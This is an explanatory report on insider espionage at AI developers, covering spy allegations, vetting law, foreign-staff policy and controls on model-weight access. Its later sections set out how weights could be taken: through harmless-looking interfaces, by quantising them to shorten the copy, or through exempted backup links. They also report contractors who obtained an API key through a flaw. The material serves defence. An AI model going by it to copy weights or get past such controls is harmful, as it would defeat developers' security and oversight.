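Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over what he saw as reckless development. In October he told a podcast that China already had spies in both companies. Asked how sure he was, he said "90%". Outlets around the world repeated the number, including NDTV, whose headline, *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, presents the claim almost as fact.

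Coxon offered very little to support his claim. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026), he said people inside the companies talked about spies, sometimes as a joke. He named nobody, said he didn't want a witch hunt, and acknowledged that he wasn't a specialist in security procedures. World Journal's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* reported that he gave no evidence, and that Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim very irresponsible.

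Coxon probably knew how colleagues talked and how easily he could have taken something himself. But a researcher who trains models wouldn't usually know about counterintelligence cases, which a company would keep to a few people, so his 90% is best read as his view of how exposed the companies are. Leading developers have supported that view by acknowledging that they can't defend against insiders who work with a foreign intelligence service. For the same reason, it isn't very reassuring that nobody has publicly exposed a Chinese agent at either company.

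The claim is also less dramatic than it sounds. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, each with an independent one in 1,300 chance of working for China. The chance that at least one of them does is then about 90%. So Coxon could be right about the company even if more than 99.9% of its employees were innocent. The share of actual threats in a group, before any evidence about an individual, is called the base rate. When it is low, most people who show even a fairly good sign of spying will be honest.

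Nationality is a poor sign of who will work for a foreign state. World Journal cites a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which 38% of top AI researchers working in the United States come from China, slightly more than come from the United States. Coxon objected to stereotyping Chinese colleagues, though he expects that the US will probably ban Chinese nationals from this work. A ban might keep out some people whom China could pressure, but it would also exclude a large part of the field's talent. It would not have stopped Saudi Arabia from recruiting Abouammo, an American, with money.

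Officials have been more careful than Coxon in what they say about individual companies. After Alfozan's arrest, FBI director Kash Patel called protecting AI secrets one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, said that commercial and state-sponsored espionage were both "realities" that AI companies and the government must guard against. Asianet Newsable noted that he cited the OpenAI case without calling it state-sponsored. According to Mint, some Trump administration officials have gone further and alleged that some Chinese nationals at technology companies share secrets with Beijing. In these statements, the officials did not identify any state agent on an AI developer's staff.

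Private experts have mostly based their arguments on how attractive the companies are as targets and how unprepared they are. Lohn described many American AI developers as relative upstarts with little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, told Axios in 2024 that he expected the next five years in AI to resemble the previous five in semiconductors, an industry that foreign spies had targeted heavily. Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, told the *Journal* that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He gave no basis for that ratio, so it shouldn't be used for planning.

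The most detailed official accusation against Chinese AI companies concerns theft from outside. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reported that in September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA accused several of them of industrial-scale distillation. Distillation means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has alleged that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. China's government rejects the accusations. Even if they are correct, they don't establish whether an insider helped, because distillation needs only a customer's access to the model.

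## Hiring, vetting and the first months in the job

Vetting, meaning checks on a person's identity, history, ties and interests, is useful against some insiders and close to useless against others, because at hiring it can only reveal what is already true. It can reveal a stolen identity, an invented degree or a stake in a rival company. But a Saudi official gave Ahmad Abouammo, a partnerships manager at Twitter, a watch and payments more than a year after he joined, so checks at hiring could not have found them.

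AI developers disclose little about how they vet staff. Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026). Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff, and OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. But Jacob Coxon, the former researcher who thinks China has spies in both companies, said that AI developers do minimal vetting and prioritize fast recruitment, according to NDTV. His account carries some weight because he went through hiring at both companies, but applicants don't see most of a background check.

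### Ranking posts by access

The employer's work starts before anyone applies, with a list of posts ranked by what their holders could take or damage. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) wrote a guide to insider risk that draws on more than 3,000 incidents, and the first of their 22 recommended practices is to identify critical assets. They warn that no organisation will ever have the money to prevent every incident, and they treat risk as a combination of likelihood and impact. An employer can't say much about how likely a stranger is to betray it, but it can estimate the impact because it decides what the post gives access to.

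In Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (July 2026), Khawam and Schnabel propose three levels of vetting at AI developers, modelled on how the US government grades government jobs by the damage their holders could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of official watch lists. Anyone who queries unreleased models, or tests whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few people who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and be vetted continuously.

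Job titles are a poor guide to these levels. An executive assistant who arranges meetings with ministers, or a contractor who resets passwords, may belong higher than a famous researcher working on a public product. The ranking also goes out of date. If Ali Alzabarah, the Twitter engineer, had kept his access to user data from an earlier arrangement, a ranking based on his current job would have placed him too low.

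### Identity

Anthropic stated in the filing for its 2026 stock market listing that applicants with false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them, according to Constantin. Anthropic also warned in the filing that outsiders could pressure employees to share data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list many risks in these filings that never materialise, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The statement about applicants is stronger evidence because it describes something that has happened, although it doesn't mean that any of them were hired.

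The safest procedure for a remote hire is to meet them in person before their first day. Someone from the company compares the new hire with the original identity document and with the person who appeared in the interviews, then hands over the laptop. A video call is less reliable because the document may be genuine but belong to somebody else, and software can alter a face on screen. Meeting in person would stop most North Korean workers using false identities, because they can't travel to the meeting. A paid stand-in could still attend, so it helps to require another office visit a few weeks later, when the new hire has to discuss their own work with colleagues.

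An identity check doesn't help against someone who applies under their own name, as Abouammo, Alzabarah and the former Google engineer Linwei Ding did.

### History and references

With the applicant's permission, the employer confirms degrees with the university and jobs with former employers, using contact details it found itself. It should also try to speak to a former supervisor whom the applicant didn't nominate. These checks can expose an invented career or a dismissal for misconduct, but many companies will confirm only dates and job titles because they fear lawsuits.

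A clean record is weak evidence that a foreign service hasn't recruited the applicant, since a competent service would choose someone who could pass vetting. It is better evidence that the applicant isn't an ordinary thief or someone with a long history of workplace feuds.

AI researchers change companies often, and some of these moves end in court. Mint notes that OpenAI and Apple have fought over whether recruits brought confidential files with them, and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued a departing engineer bound for OpenAI on similar grounds. A developer should tell recruits in writing to bring nothing from their former employers. If an applicant offers a rival's secrets in an interview, the developer should take it as a warning sign that the applicant would treat its own secrets the same way.

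### Outside interests and foreign ties

The employer then asks about outside jobs, companies the applicant has founded or invested in, grants and scholarships, foreign recruitment programmes, and dealings with foreign governments. US research funders already use common disclosure forms, require academics to declare all sources of research funding, and bar them from foreign talent programmes that the government considers malign, according to the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025). A developer could adapt those forms and give the same version to everyone.

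Asking about conflicts of interest lets the employer deal with them early, because most people who have one are honest about it. The answers also create a record, so if a search of company registers later turns up an undeclared directorship, the employer can dismiss the person for lying without proving theft.

The duty to disclose has to continue after hiring, because outside interests often appear later. Google hired Ding in 2019, and a Chinese start-up offered him a senior post in June 2022, according to the US indictment. A Saudi royal was in regular contact with the OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan and tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, according to a court filing cited in The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*.

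A determined liar will answer "no", as Ji Chaoqun did to the US Army, and Abouammo never declared his watch. Honest employees may also keep quiet if they expect a declaration to damage their career. Foreign staff have more to fear, because losing their job can mean losing their visa. Anthropic has warned investors that the US government might take immigration action against its employees because of the company's views on AI policy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*, though the filing didn't claim that this had happened. A developer that wants candid answers should say in advance who will see them and what will happen after an ordinary declaration, such as an advisory role or a brother in a foreign ministry.

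### Making the decision within the law

The hiring manager usually wants the post filled, so someone else should make the final security decision for the most sensitive posts. That person can approve the hire, approve it with narrower access, wait for a missing answer or an export licence, or refuse. They should write down how the reason for the decision relates to the post. For example, "has an undeclared stake in a competitor" is a usable reason, but "has family in China" tells a reviewer little about what the person would do and may lead to a lawsuit.

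#### Nationality and citizenship

US law generally bars private employers from hiring, firing or recruiting on the basis of citizenship, immigration status or national origin, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024). The department's investigators had found employers breaking the law because they misunderstood export control rules.

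JD Supra's *Anti-Discrimination Concerns in Light of U.S. Export Control Compliance Requirements* warns that hiring only "US persons" to comply with export controls could violate both immigration law and Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. "US persons" is the export-law term for citizens, permanent residents and some refugees. Employers can restrict a post to citizens when a law, regulation or government contract requires it, as with some defence jobs. A developer can't claim this exception just because it considers its work important to national security.

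The order and wording of questions also matter. General Motors had required permanent residents to show a foreign passport as a condition of employment. The National Law Review reported that the company agreed in a 2023 settlement with the Justice Department to stop this and to separate its check on permission to work from its export-control assessment. The lesson for a developer is to use separate forms, and preferably separate staff, for the two checks.

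#### Background reports

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an employer to get an applicant's written permission before it buys a background report from an outside firm. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must give them a copy.

California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, also has an Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. An employer that uses an outside investigator must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written authorisation, and let the applicant request the report. In Senate testimony cited by Khawam and Schnabel, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, said these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all. He argued that companies should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the candidate.

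Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could do the sensitive part of the vetting and send the company only a recommendation about access, or that Congress could override the state procedures for a narrow set of posts. Either would protect intelligence sources, but would leave a wrongly suspected applicant with little chance to correct a mistake and the employer acting on advice it couldn't examine. Mistaken identity is common enough in background checks that any such scheme would need an independent appeal.

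#### Export rules

Showing technology to a foreign colleague can count as exporting it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs most export controls, calls this a deemed export. Its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) define it as releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The law treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in San Francisco explains a controlled design to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the company has exported the design to China. The definition excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs.

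Only some technology is controlled. Unless an exception applies, an employer needs a licence to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national if it would need one to send the same technology to that person's home country, according to the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The rules don't apply to permanent residents or naturalised citizens, according to the bureau's *Deemed exports*. Refugees and people with asylum are also exempt, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination When Complying with US Export Control Laws* (2023).

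AI makes the rules harder to apply, because a model can produce controlled information that nobody had stored in a file. Khawam and Schnabel give the example of someone who tests a model before release by asking it about chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and who might receive controlled information in the answers. They recommend that developers adopt a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. The defence and semiconductor industries have used such plans for decades.

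A developer that needs a licence must apply separately for each person and keep that person away from the controlled work until the licence arrives. Nationals of partner countries can often use an exception, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The separate rules on defence technology are stricter, with a general policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel think developers may have to exclude them from some weapons-related tests, but not from working with models altogether.

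On 12 June 2026 the bureau told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Because the rules can change this quickly, any developer with many foreign staff would be wise to know in advance which of its projects could continue under such an order.

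### What a government clearance adds

The US government has much more freedom in deciding who may see classified information than a private employer has in hiring. It normally restricts clearances to citizens, and an applicant's history must show loyalty, reliability and freedom from conflicting allegiances. Applicants have to satisfy the government that granting a clearance is safe, whereas a private employer usually looks for a reason to reject someone it wants to hire.

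Government investigators can also consult intelligence and law enforcement records that no company can see. Lying to them is a federal crime, while an applicant who lies to a private employer normally risks only losing the job. Under published guidelines, the government can consider foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. Khawam and Schnabel want developers to adapt these guidelines for their most sensitive posts.

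Requiring clearances for AI developers' staff would cause delays. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that federal hiring and clearance procedures are too slow to bring outside AI specialists into government in a national security crisis. That study concerns government jobs, but developers hire thousands of people and would probably depend on the same investigators.

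A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting staff. If the agencies limited this help to the few people who could copy weights or disable safeguards, they could give a developer the check it is least able to do itself, without making every engineer wait.

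### Opening access in stages

During probation, a new employee should get access as particular tasks require it. An engineer might start with training material and one self-contained project, then get their team's code, and get access to unreleased models only after a manager explains why they need it and a second person agrees. Time in the job shouldn't be enough to move to the next stage, and most staff would never get access to model weights.

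Staged access limits what an impostor can take before somebody notices strange working hours or remote-control software. It also gives slower checks time to finish. According to JD Supra, the Justice Department expects employers to allow a reasonable time for an export licence if they can't keep the new hire away from controlled technology. Staged access lets the new hire do useful work while the company waits.

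An infiltrator willing to wait will get through probation, as will the many people who become a threat only later. Abouammo first looked up the Saudi critic's details about thirteen months after joining, by which time most probation periods would have ended.

These delays set back developers' work, because a researcher who can't read a neighbouring team's code may repeat its mistakes. Developers might also lose a recruit with several offers to a company that gives full access on the first day. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", The Indian Express reported. According to the same report, anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. Granting access in stages does little in a system like that, because the first permission a new engineer needs already exposes most of what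 the later stages should protect.

The stages should depend on the post and apply to everyone who holds it. A longer probation for foreign staff would raise the legal problems described above, and an intelligence service could avoid it by sending a citizen.

### Training new staff

New staff also need to know how outsiders might approach them. The most detailed public account of such training, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint, mostly concerns OpenAI. Besides telling stories about a parent at a playground and seducers at a hotel, the company warns employees that outsiders might offer them money or eavesdrop on them in cafés. It tells them not to wear its logo outside the office and to use screen protectors on public transport. They should also wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaning or kitchen staff. The company repeats the advice often, including on Slack.

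These precautions take very little effort. Erasing whiteboards protects research ideas from everyone who later enters the room. Not wearing the company logo makes an employee harder to pick out in a café, though it won't stop someone who has already found them on LinkedIn.

Security training should warn staff that foreign intelligence services may use romantic or sexual relationships to get information. Developers should include executives in this training, since they know the company's plans and are the easiest people to identify.

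Developers should give employees specific advice about foreign travel. They could also lend travellers a laptop without sensitive files, give them a number to call if something happens, and ask them about unusual contacts when they return. They should do this for every employee who visits a given country, including those going home to see their parents.

The larger weakness in the reported training is that nearly all its spies are strangers. Abouammo's recruiter was an important client whom his job required him to help, and Ding's case didn't involve a handler approaching him in a playground. Staff need to practise noticing when a relationship changes, for instance when a client sends an expensive gift or a friend offers money for an "industry overview". Practising what to say and whom to tell is likely to work better than clicking through slides, because someone who knows the right answer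 in a quiz may still not make an awkward report about a friend.

### Repeating the checks

Most vetting happens at hiring, when the employer knows the person least. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells tools for detecting insider risks, told the *Journal* that employers traditionally verify someone's identity and then trust them, so they can miss threats that develop over time. Nahum has a commercial interest in this view, but the Twitter cases support it.

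A developer should repeat the relevant checks when someone moves to a post with greater access, takes on an outside role or reports a serious change in circumstances. It can also ask everyone in the highest-ranked posts to renew their disclosures once a year. Relying only on fixed intervals leaves gaps that insiders can exploit. The US government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances every five years and relied mainly on self-reporting in between. Some convicted spies said they had treated those years as an opportunity, and some had planned to leave before the next investigation.

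The government has since moved towards continuous vetting, which draws on records such as arrests, finances and travel. A private developer can search for new directorships and court judgments, though it needs permission for some reports and has to decide how much of its employees' lives to examine. These searches could reveal debt or a hidden company, but they would probably have missed Alzabarah and wouldn't reveal a threat made to an employee's mother.

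### Does vetting predict betrayal?

The best-known evidence comes from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre that studies personnel security. It examined more than 200 Americans convicted of espionage-related offences since the Second World War. All but one appear to have started their government jobs with no intention of betraying the government. The exception was Ana Montes, an intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba. The others presumably deserved to pass their first vetting and developed money problems, grievances or divided loyalties later. Martin and Mercer also found that most known insiders turned after joining.

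PERSEREC's count can't show whether vetting works, because it covers only people whom the government hired and later caught. It leaves out people whom vetting rejected or discouraged from applying, as well as infiltrators who were never caught. Nearly all the convicted spies turned after they were hired. Researchers would see this pattern if vetting stopped every hostile applicant, but also if it stopped none and hostile applicants were rare. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to hire people who failed vetting and see what they did.

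More than 20 million people held US clearances over the same period, so roughly one in 100,000 became a convicted spy. The true share is higher because some spies escaped detection, but it is still small. A vetting method that flagged 90% of future spies and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would be far better than anything anyone has demonstrated, yet among 100,000 people it would flag about one spy and 1,000 innocent people.

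AI developers might face a higher rate of spies. Coxon's "90%" would be right for a company of 3,000 if one employee in 1,300 worked for China. At that rate, the same method would flag about two spies and 30 innocent people. The company could investigate all 32 carefully, but it couldn't justify dismissing them all. With a realistic error rate, the list would be several times longer.

Vetting is therefore a poor way to identify spies, but a reasonable way to screen out applicants with false identities or known conflicts of interest. The developer still has to limit the damage that anyone who passes could do, in case it has misjudged them.

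### The dispute over foreign staff

Some people want developers to restrict foreign staff much as defence contractors do. Coxon has called for mandatory background checks and possibly hiring rules like those in aerospace, NDTV reported. Humans First, a group that campaigns for democratic oversight of AI, has warned that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information. Its chair, Amy Kremer, said a spy could learn a company's research plans and partners without stealing a model, according to Mint, but her reported remarks don't propose a hiring rule. Trump administration officials considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models. The industry's objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June 2026, Khawam and Schnabel write, citing *The Information*.

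Politicians have made their fullest case for restrictions in a parallel debate about the US government's national laboratories. In January 2026 eleven senators asked the Energy Secretary to ban Chinese citizens from working there. They argued that vetting isn't enough because Chinese law forces citizens to help the intelligence services and Beijing can put pressure on people abroad, according to *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026). Mike Lee, who chairs the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, has held a hearing on the subject, and he and Senator Tom Cotton have introduced a bill, the GATE Act, to limit access. They point to more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in the 2025 financial year, as reported in *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many of the visitors misused their access.

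Coercion is a serious problem for vetting, because vetting assesses the applicant, and honest people who would pass can still be coerced. A researcher who is entirely loyal to her employer could be made to choose between protecting its secrets and protecting her parents in Shanghai.

Khawam and Schnabel would judge people individually, according to their access, contacts and conduct. They note that even US rules on defence technology don't always treat nationality alone as decisive. For certain transfers, a company can screen employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel, business interests or continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals.

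Their main argument is about talent. They cite an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. They also cite MacroPolo's finding that 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. The newspaper *World Journal* applied the same 38% figure to top researchers working in the United States, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.

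None of these figures gives the share that a ban would exclude. Many people born or educated abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, and developers don't publish the nationalities of their staff. *Newsweek* counted 219 approvals of H-1B work visas for Anthropic in fiscal years 2021 to 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, but approvals aren't a headcount, and the total leaves out people on other visas.

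Excluded researchers would also take their skills elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists argues that a scientist denied a federal grant over foreign ties still has the idea, and now has more reason to look for money abroad. China recruits actively, and Khawam and Schnabel call it the main alternative destination for AI researchers, so a ban meant to keep knowledge from China could send some of it there.

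The known cases are awkward for both positions.

| Case | A rule admitting only US citizens | An individual review at hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Abouammo, Twitter (convicted) | No effect, as he was a citizen | Little to find, as the Saudi approach came later |
| Alzabarah, Twitter (charged, not tried) | Would have excluded him | Would have shown a Saudi scholarship, but none of the later contacts |
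| Ding, Google (convicted) | Would have excluded him, as a Chinese national | Might have found nothing, as the start-up's offer came later |
| Ji, US Army Reserve (convicted) | Would have excluded him | Failed, because he lied about his contacts |
| North Korean remote workers (several convictions of accomplices) | No effect on workers using Americans' identities | Would work only with a strong identity check |

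A citizens-only rule would have kept out Alzabarah, Ding and Ji, whom an initial review would probably have passed. But this table includes only people who did something wrong or are accused of it, and leaves out the thousands of foreign researchers who did nothing wrong and whom the same rule would have excluded. Restricting sensitive work to citizens also doesn't remove the problem, since PERSEREC's 200 convicted spies were Americans. That figure isn't evidence that citizens are more or less trustworthy than foreigners, because the government gave foreigners almost no chance to betray the same secrets.

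The details of a restriction also determine who it excludes. Export law treats permanent residents much like citizens, so a rule copied from it would not have excluded Alfozan, who is a Saudi citizen and a permanent resident.

Supporters of individual vetting tend to overlook that it can turn into something close to a nationality ban. Nearly every researcher who grew up in China has relatives there, visits them and keeps in touch with Chinese nationals, so reviewers who treat each of these as a sign of risk will exclude nearly all such researchers. To assess applicants individually, reviewers have to ask questions that distinguish between them, such as whether a relative works for the security services, whether an official has already made contact, or whether the applicant depends on money from a state body.

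Discrimination law currently bars private developers from imposing a general ban unless the government requires one. If the government acts, the strongest case is for extra restrictions on the few posts whose holders could copy model weights. A single coerced person in one of those posts could do enormous damage, and the restrictions would affect few careers. The case for restricting research staff as a whole is much weaker. Developers would lose the most talent by excluding them, and the citizens who replaced them would know the same ideas and could sell those ideas, as Abouammo sold his access.

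## Controlling access to model weights

Vetting will miss some insiders, so a developer also has to limit what a trusted employee could steal. Model weights are easier to protect this way than most secrets, because very few employees need to read the weights, even though almost all of them use the models.

### Who needs what

Developers store a trained model's weights as large files on servers in a data centre. To run the model, the servers load the weights into the memory of specialised chips, which use them to turn a user's text into an answer. The user never handles the weights. Developers also save copies called checkpoints during training in case something goes wrong, and a late checkpoint can be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. Researchers create further versions when they fine-tune a model (train it a little more for a particular purpose).

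RAND's report on weights distinguishes several kinds of access. At SL3 it limits how many people may have the riskier kinds.

| Work | Access it requires | RAND's limit at SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model, as most staff and all customers do | Send text and receive answers | No limit |
| Fine-tuning | Send training signals through a restricted interface | Trusted researchers only |
| Experiments with the researcher's own code | Run the code next to the weights, with a cap on output | 100 people |
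| Unrestricted experiments | Read the weights inside an isolated network | 50 people |
| Setting up a model in a new data centre | Copy the weights | 20 people |

A developer can cut off a person's ability to query a model on its servers, but it cannot revoke access to weights that the person has copied. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program send queries to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and closed the route the same day. This ended the contractors' access because they had not taken any weights.

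### Fewer copies

At SL2, RAND allows weights only on servers, never on laptops, and expects the developer either to block unapproved copies or to search its network for them regularly. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines it doesn't share with other organisations. An employee can no longer make an extra copy alone. Before the company runs a model in a new data centre, several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, have to approve a fixed number of copies.

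Restricting access to weights makes research somewhat less convenient. A researcher who wants to examine a model with her own tools has to wait for time on an approved server, and she can't keep an old version in case it turns out to be interesting.

Access controls usually fail because of a forgotten copy, such as a checkpoint from an abandoned experiment or a backup made before the rules changed. A thief who finds one can bypass the protections on the official copies. The developer therefore has to keep searching for copies after the first clean-up, including compressed versions, which have different names and sizes from the original.

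### Fewer people with read access

Least privilege means giving each person only the access their current task requires. Companies often start with broad roles instead. RAND accepts this at SL1, where all of engineering might share one role. At SL2, a whole development team can still have access to the weights, but RAND expects the security team to track permissions and frequently remove unnecessary ones.

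The team could list everyone who can read the weights, check who has done so in the past three months, and revoke access for the others unless they can name a task they need it for. Many of those tasks will turn out to need only narrower access.

#### Illustration 1: the number of people with access

If each person with access has an independent 0.1% chance each year of acting for an outsider, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people does so in a given year is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1,000). With 50 people, it is about 5%.

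The 0.1% is only an example, and the true figure could be much higher. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, argued that no chief executive has 50 employees they could trust with at least 98% confidence not to steal the weights, given the weights' value and the ways an outsider could bribe or threaten people. Even with 98% confidence in each of the 50, the chance of a leak would be almost two-thirds.

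A developer that cut the list of people with access to its model weights from 1,000 to 50 could lose the whole benefit if outsiders learned who the 50 were and concentrated on recruiting them. If this raised each person's chance of stealing the weights from 0.1% to 2%, the overall risk would be about the same as before the cut. The developer should therefore keep the list confidential.

Limiting access to a few people also creates bottlenecks. If a training run fails at night and the three people who can diagnose it are asleep, thousands of expensive chips may sit idle until morning. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to something like the low tens, while others called such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The disagreement matters less if most researchers can do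 their work without reading the weights.

### Narrow interfaces

A narrow interface lets someone use the weights for a task without being able to copy them. RAND requires one at SL3 and describes three ways to build it:

- The developer offers only functions that its security team has reviewed. For ordinary use, text goes in and text comes out. For fine-tuning, a researcher sends numerical inputs, receives the results from the model's last layer, and sends back correction signals, known as gradients.
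- Researchers run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but only a small amount of data can leave it. RAND suggests a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte for each researcher.
- Researchers work freely on an isolated network, in a room where guards or scanners stop anyone from bringing in or removing a storage device.

These arrangements would disrupt a lot of current work. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, needs full access to the weights and so doesn't fit any of the three arrangements. Interpretability researchers often work on safety, so the arrangements could slow a developer's safety research unless it pays to rebuild their tools.

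An interface that looks harmless can also leak model weights. A function that returns a single weight reveals almost nothing in one call, but a script could call it repeatedly until it had the whole model. RAND warns that an engineer could also extract the weights through an interface that accepts any loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors. At SL4, all outside connections go through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code, which leaves fewer functions to check.

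### Two-person authorisation

Two-person authorisation requires a second, independent person to approve a sensitive action. At SL3, RAND applies the rule to changes in sensitive code, and security staff must also review any sensitive action before it goes ahead. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that controls access to the weights. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over two employees' laptops could propose a malicious change and approve it overnight. At SL5, nobody may be alone with the system, including authorised users.

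#### Illustration 2: two people who have to collude

In the first illustration, each of 50 people has a 0.1% yearly chance of acting for an outsider. If a theft needs two of them to collude, the chance that at least two do so in the same year is about 0.1%, compared with about 5% for at least one. Among 1,000 people, the chance of at least two would still be about 26%, so a two-person rule doesn't remove the need to keep the access list short.

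The 0.1% figure holds only if each person turns independently, and recruitment often doesn't work that way. An outsider who has recruited one engineer can ask her which colleagues are in debt or angry with the company. If she could bring in a second person one time in ten, the chance of a colluding pair would be about five times higher. Abouammo said he introduced Alzabarah, his colleague at Twitter, to Saudi officials.

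The second person may also be honest but careless. Nearly every request an approver sees is legitimate, so approving becomes a habit. If a lone insider can find one colleague who approves requests without reading them, the risk returns to about 5%.

A developer can have the access system choose who approves each request, preferably someone from another team. The request should show exactly which files the person wants, for how long, and how much data could leave the system. The security team can also send occasional test requests that should be refused, and count how many are approved.

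The main drawbacks of requiring approval for access are delay and interruption. A global research team needs approvers available in every time zone, and each approver has to understand the work well enough to recognise a strange request. If the company saves money by using too few approvers, they will have less time to read each request.

### Access that expires

At SL3, nobody has permanent access to the weights. Permission expires after a set period, and the person has to request it again. This removes leftover access of the kind Alzabarah may have had at Twitter, and it shortens the time that a stolen laptop or password is useful.

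A researcher's permission to use the weights will sometimes expire in the middle of a long experiment. One solution is to give the experiment its own permission, which lets it finish but doesn't let the researcher open the weights for anything else.

Time limits on access are ineffective when permissions renew automatically, because access then lasts indefinitely. They also fail when the period is long enough for a theft. Someone with a fast connection could copy a large model in a few hours, so even an eight-hour permission may be too long.

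### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. At SL3, RAND's cap applies mainly to researchers who run their own code next to the weights. At SL4, the cap applies to every connection and is built into the hardware, for instance with low-bandwidth cables, so nobody can raise it by changing a setting. RAND suggests keeping the total data leaving the site in a year below about 5% of the size of the weights, but says the right threshold needs more research.

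#### Illustration 3: how long a copy takes

Sending a 2-terabyte file, which contains 16 trillion bits, takes about 18.5 days if the transfer rate is capped at 10 megabits per second. At 1 gigabit per second, it takes under 5 hours.

RAND notes that models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight. If the original uses 16, a thief can shrink the file to a quarter of its size before sending it.

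| Limit on outgoing data | Full 2-terabyte file | Copy at a quarter of the size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 5% of the file's size per year | 20 years | 5 years |

In some designs, even part of a model might be dangerous. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size. On that assumption, the cap of 10 megabits per second would delay a thief by less than two days. Such a cap can stop a theft only if the security team notices it in time.

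For SL3, RAND recommends that the data leaving in a year total less than 1% of the weights' size, and gives the example of 50 accounts with a quota of 1 gigabyte a month each. Together those accounts could remove 600 gigabytes a year, which is 30% of a 2-terabyte file and far above the 1% limit. One researcher would still need more than 160 years to take the full file, so the quota works well against a single thief. But a developer should set the total first and then divide it among researchers.

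RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about egress limits. Some called them an incredibly useful form of prevention that wouldn't significantly limit legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. The answer probably depends partly on what the server does. A researcher who needs only a chart or a few test scores can work within a low cap. It is much harder to run a server that answers customers under one. For a 2-terabyte model, a cap of 5% of the model's size a year allows about 3 kilobytes a second, enough to send text to roughly eight users at once at a typical speed.

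The cap also has to cover every route by which weights could leave. Companies tend to exempt backups and links between data centres, which need to move whole models quickly, and a thief will look for those exemptions. A network egress limit also can't stop someone from carrying weights out on a storage drive, so RAND wants staff at SL4 to remove or glue shut the USB ports on the protected machines and leave their phones outside.

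### Encrypting weights while the model runs

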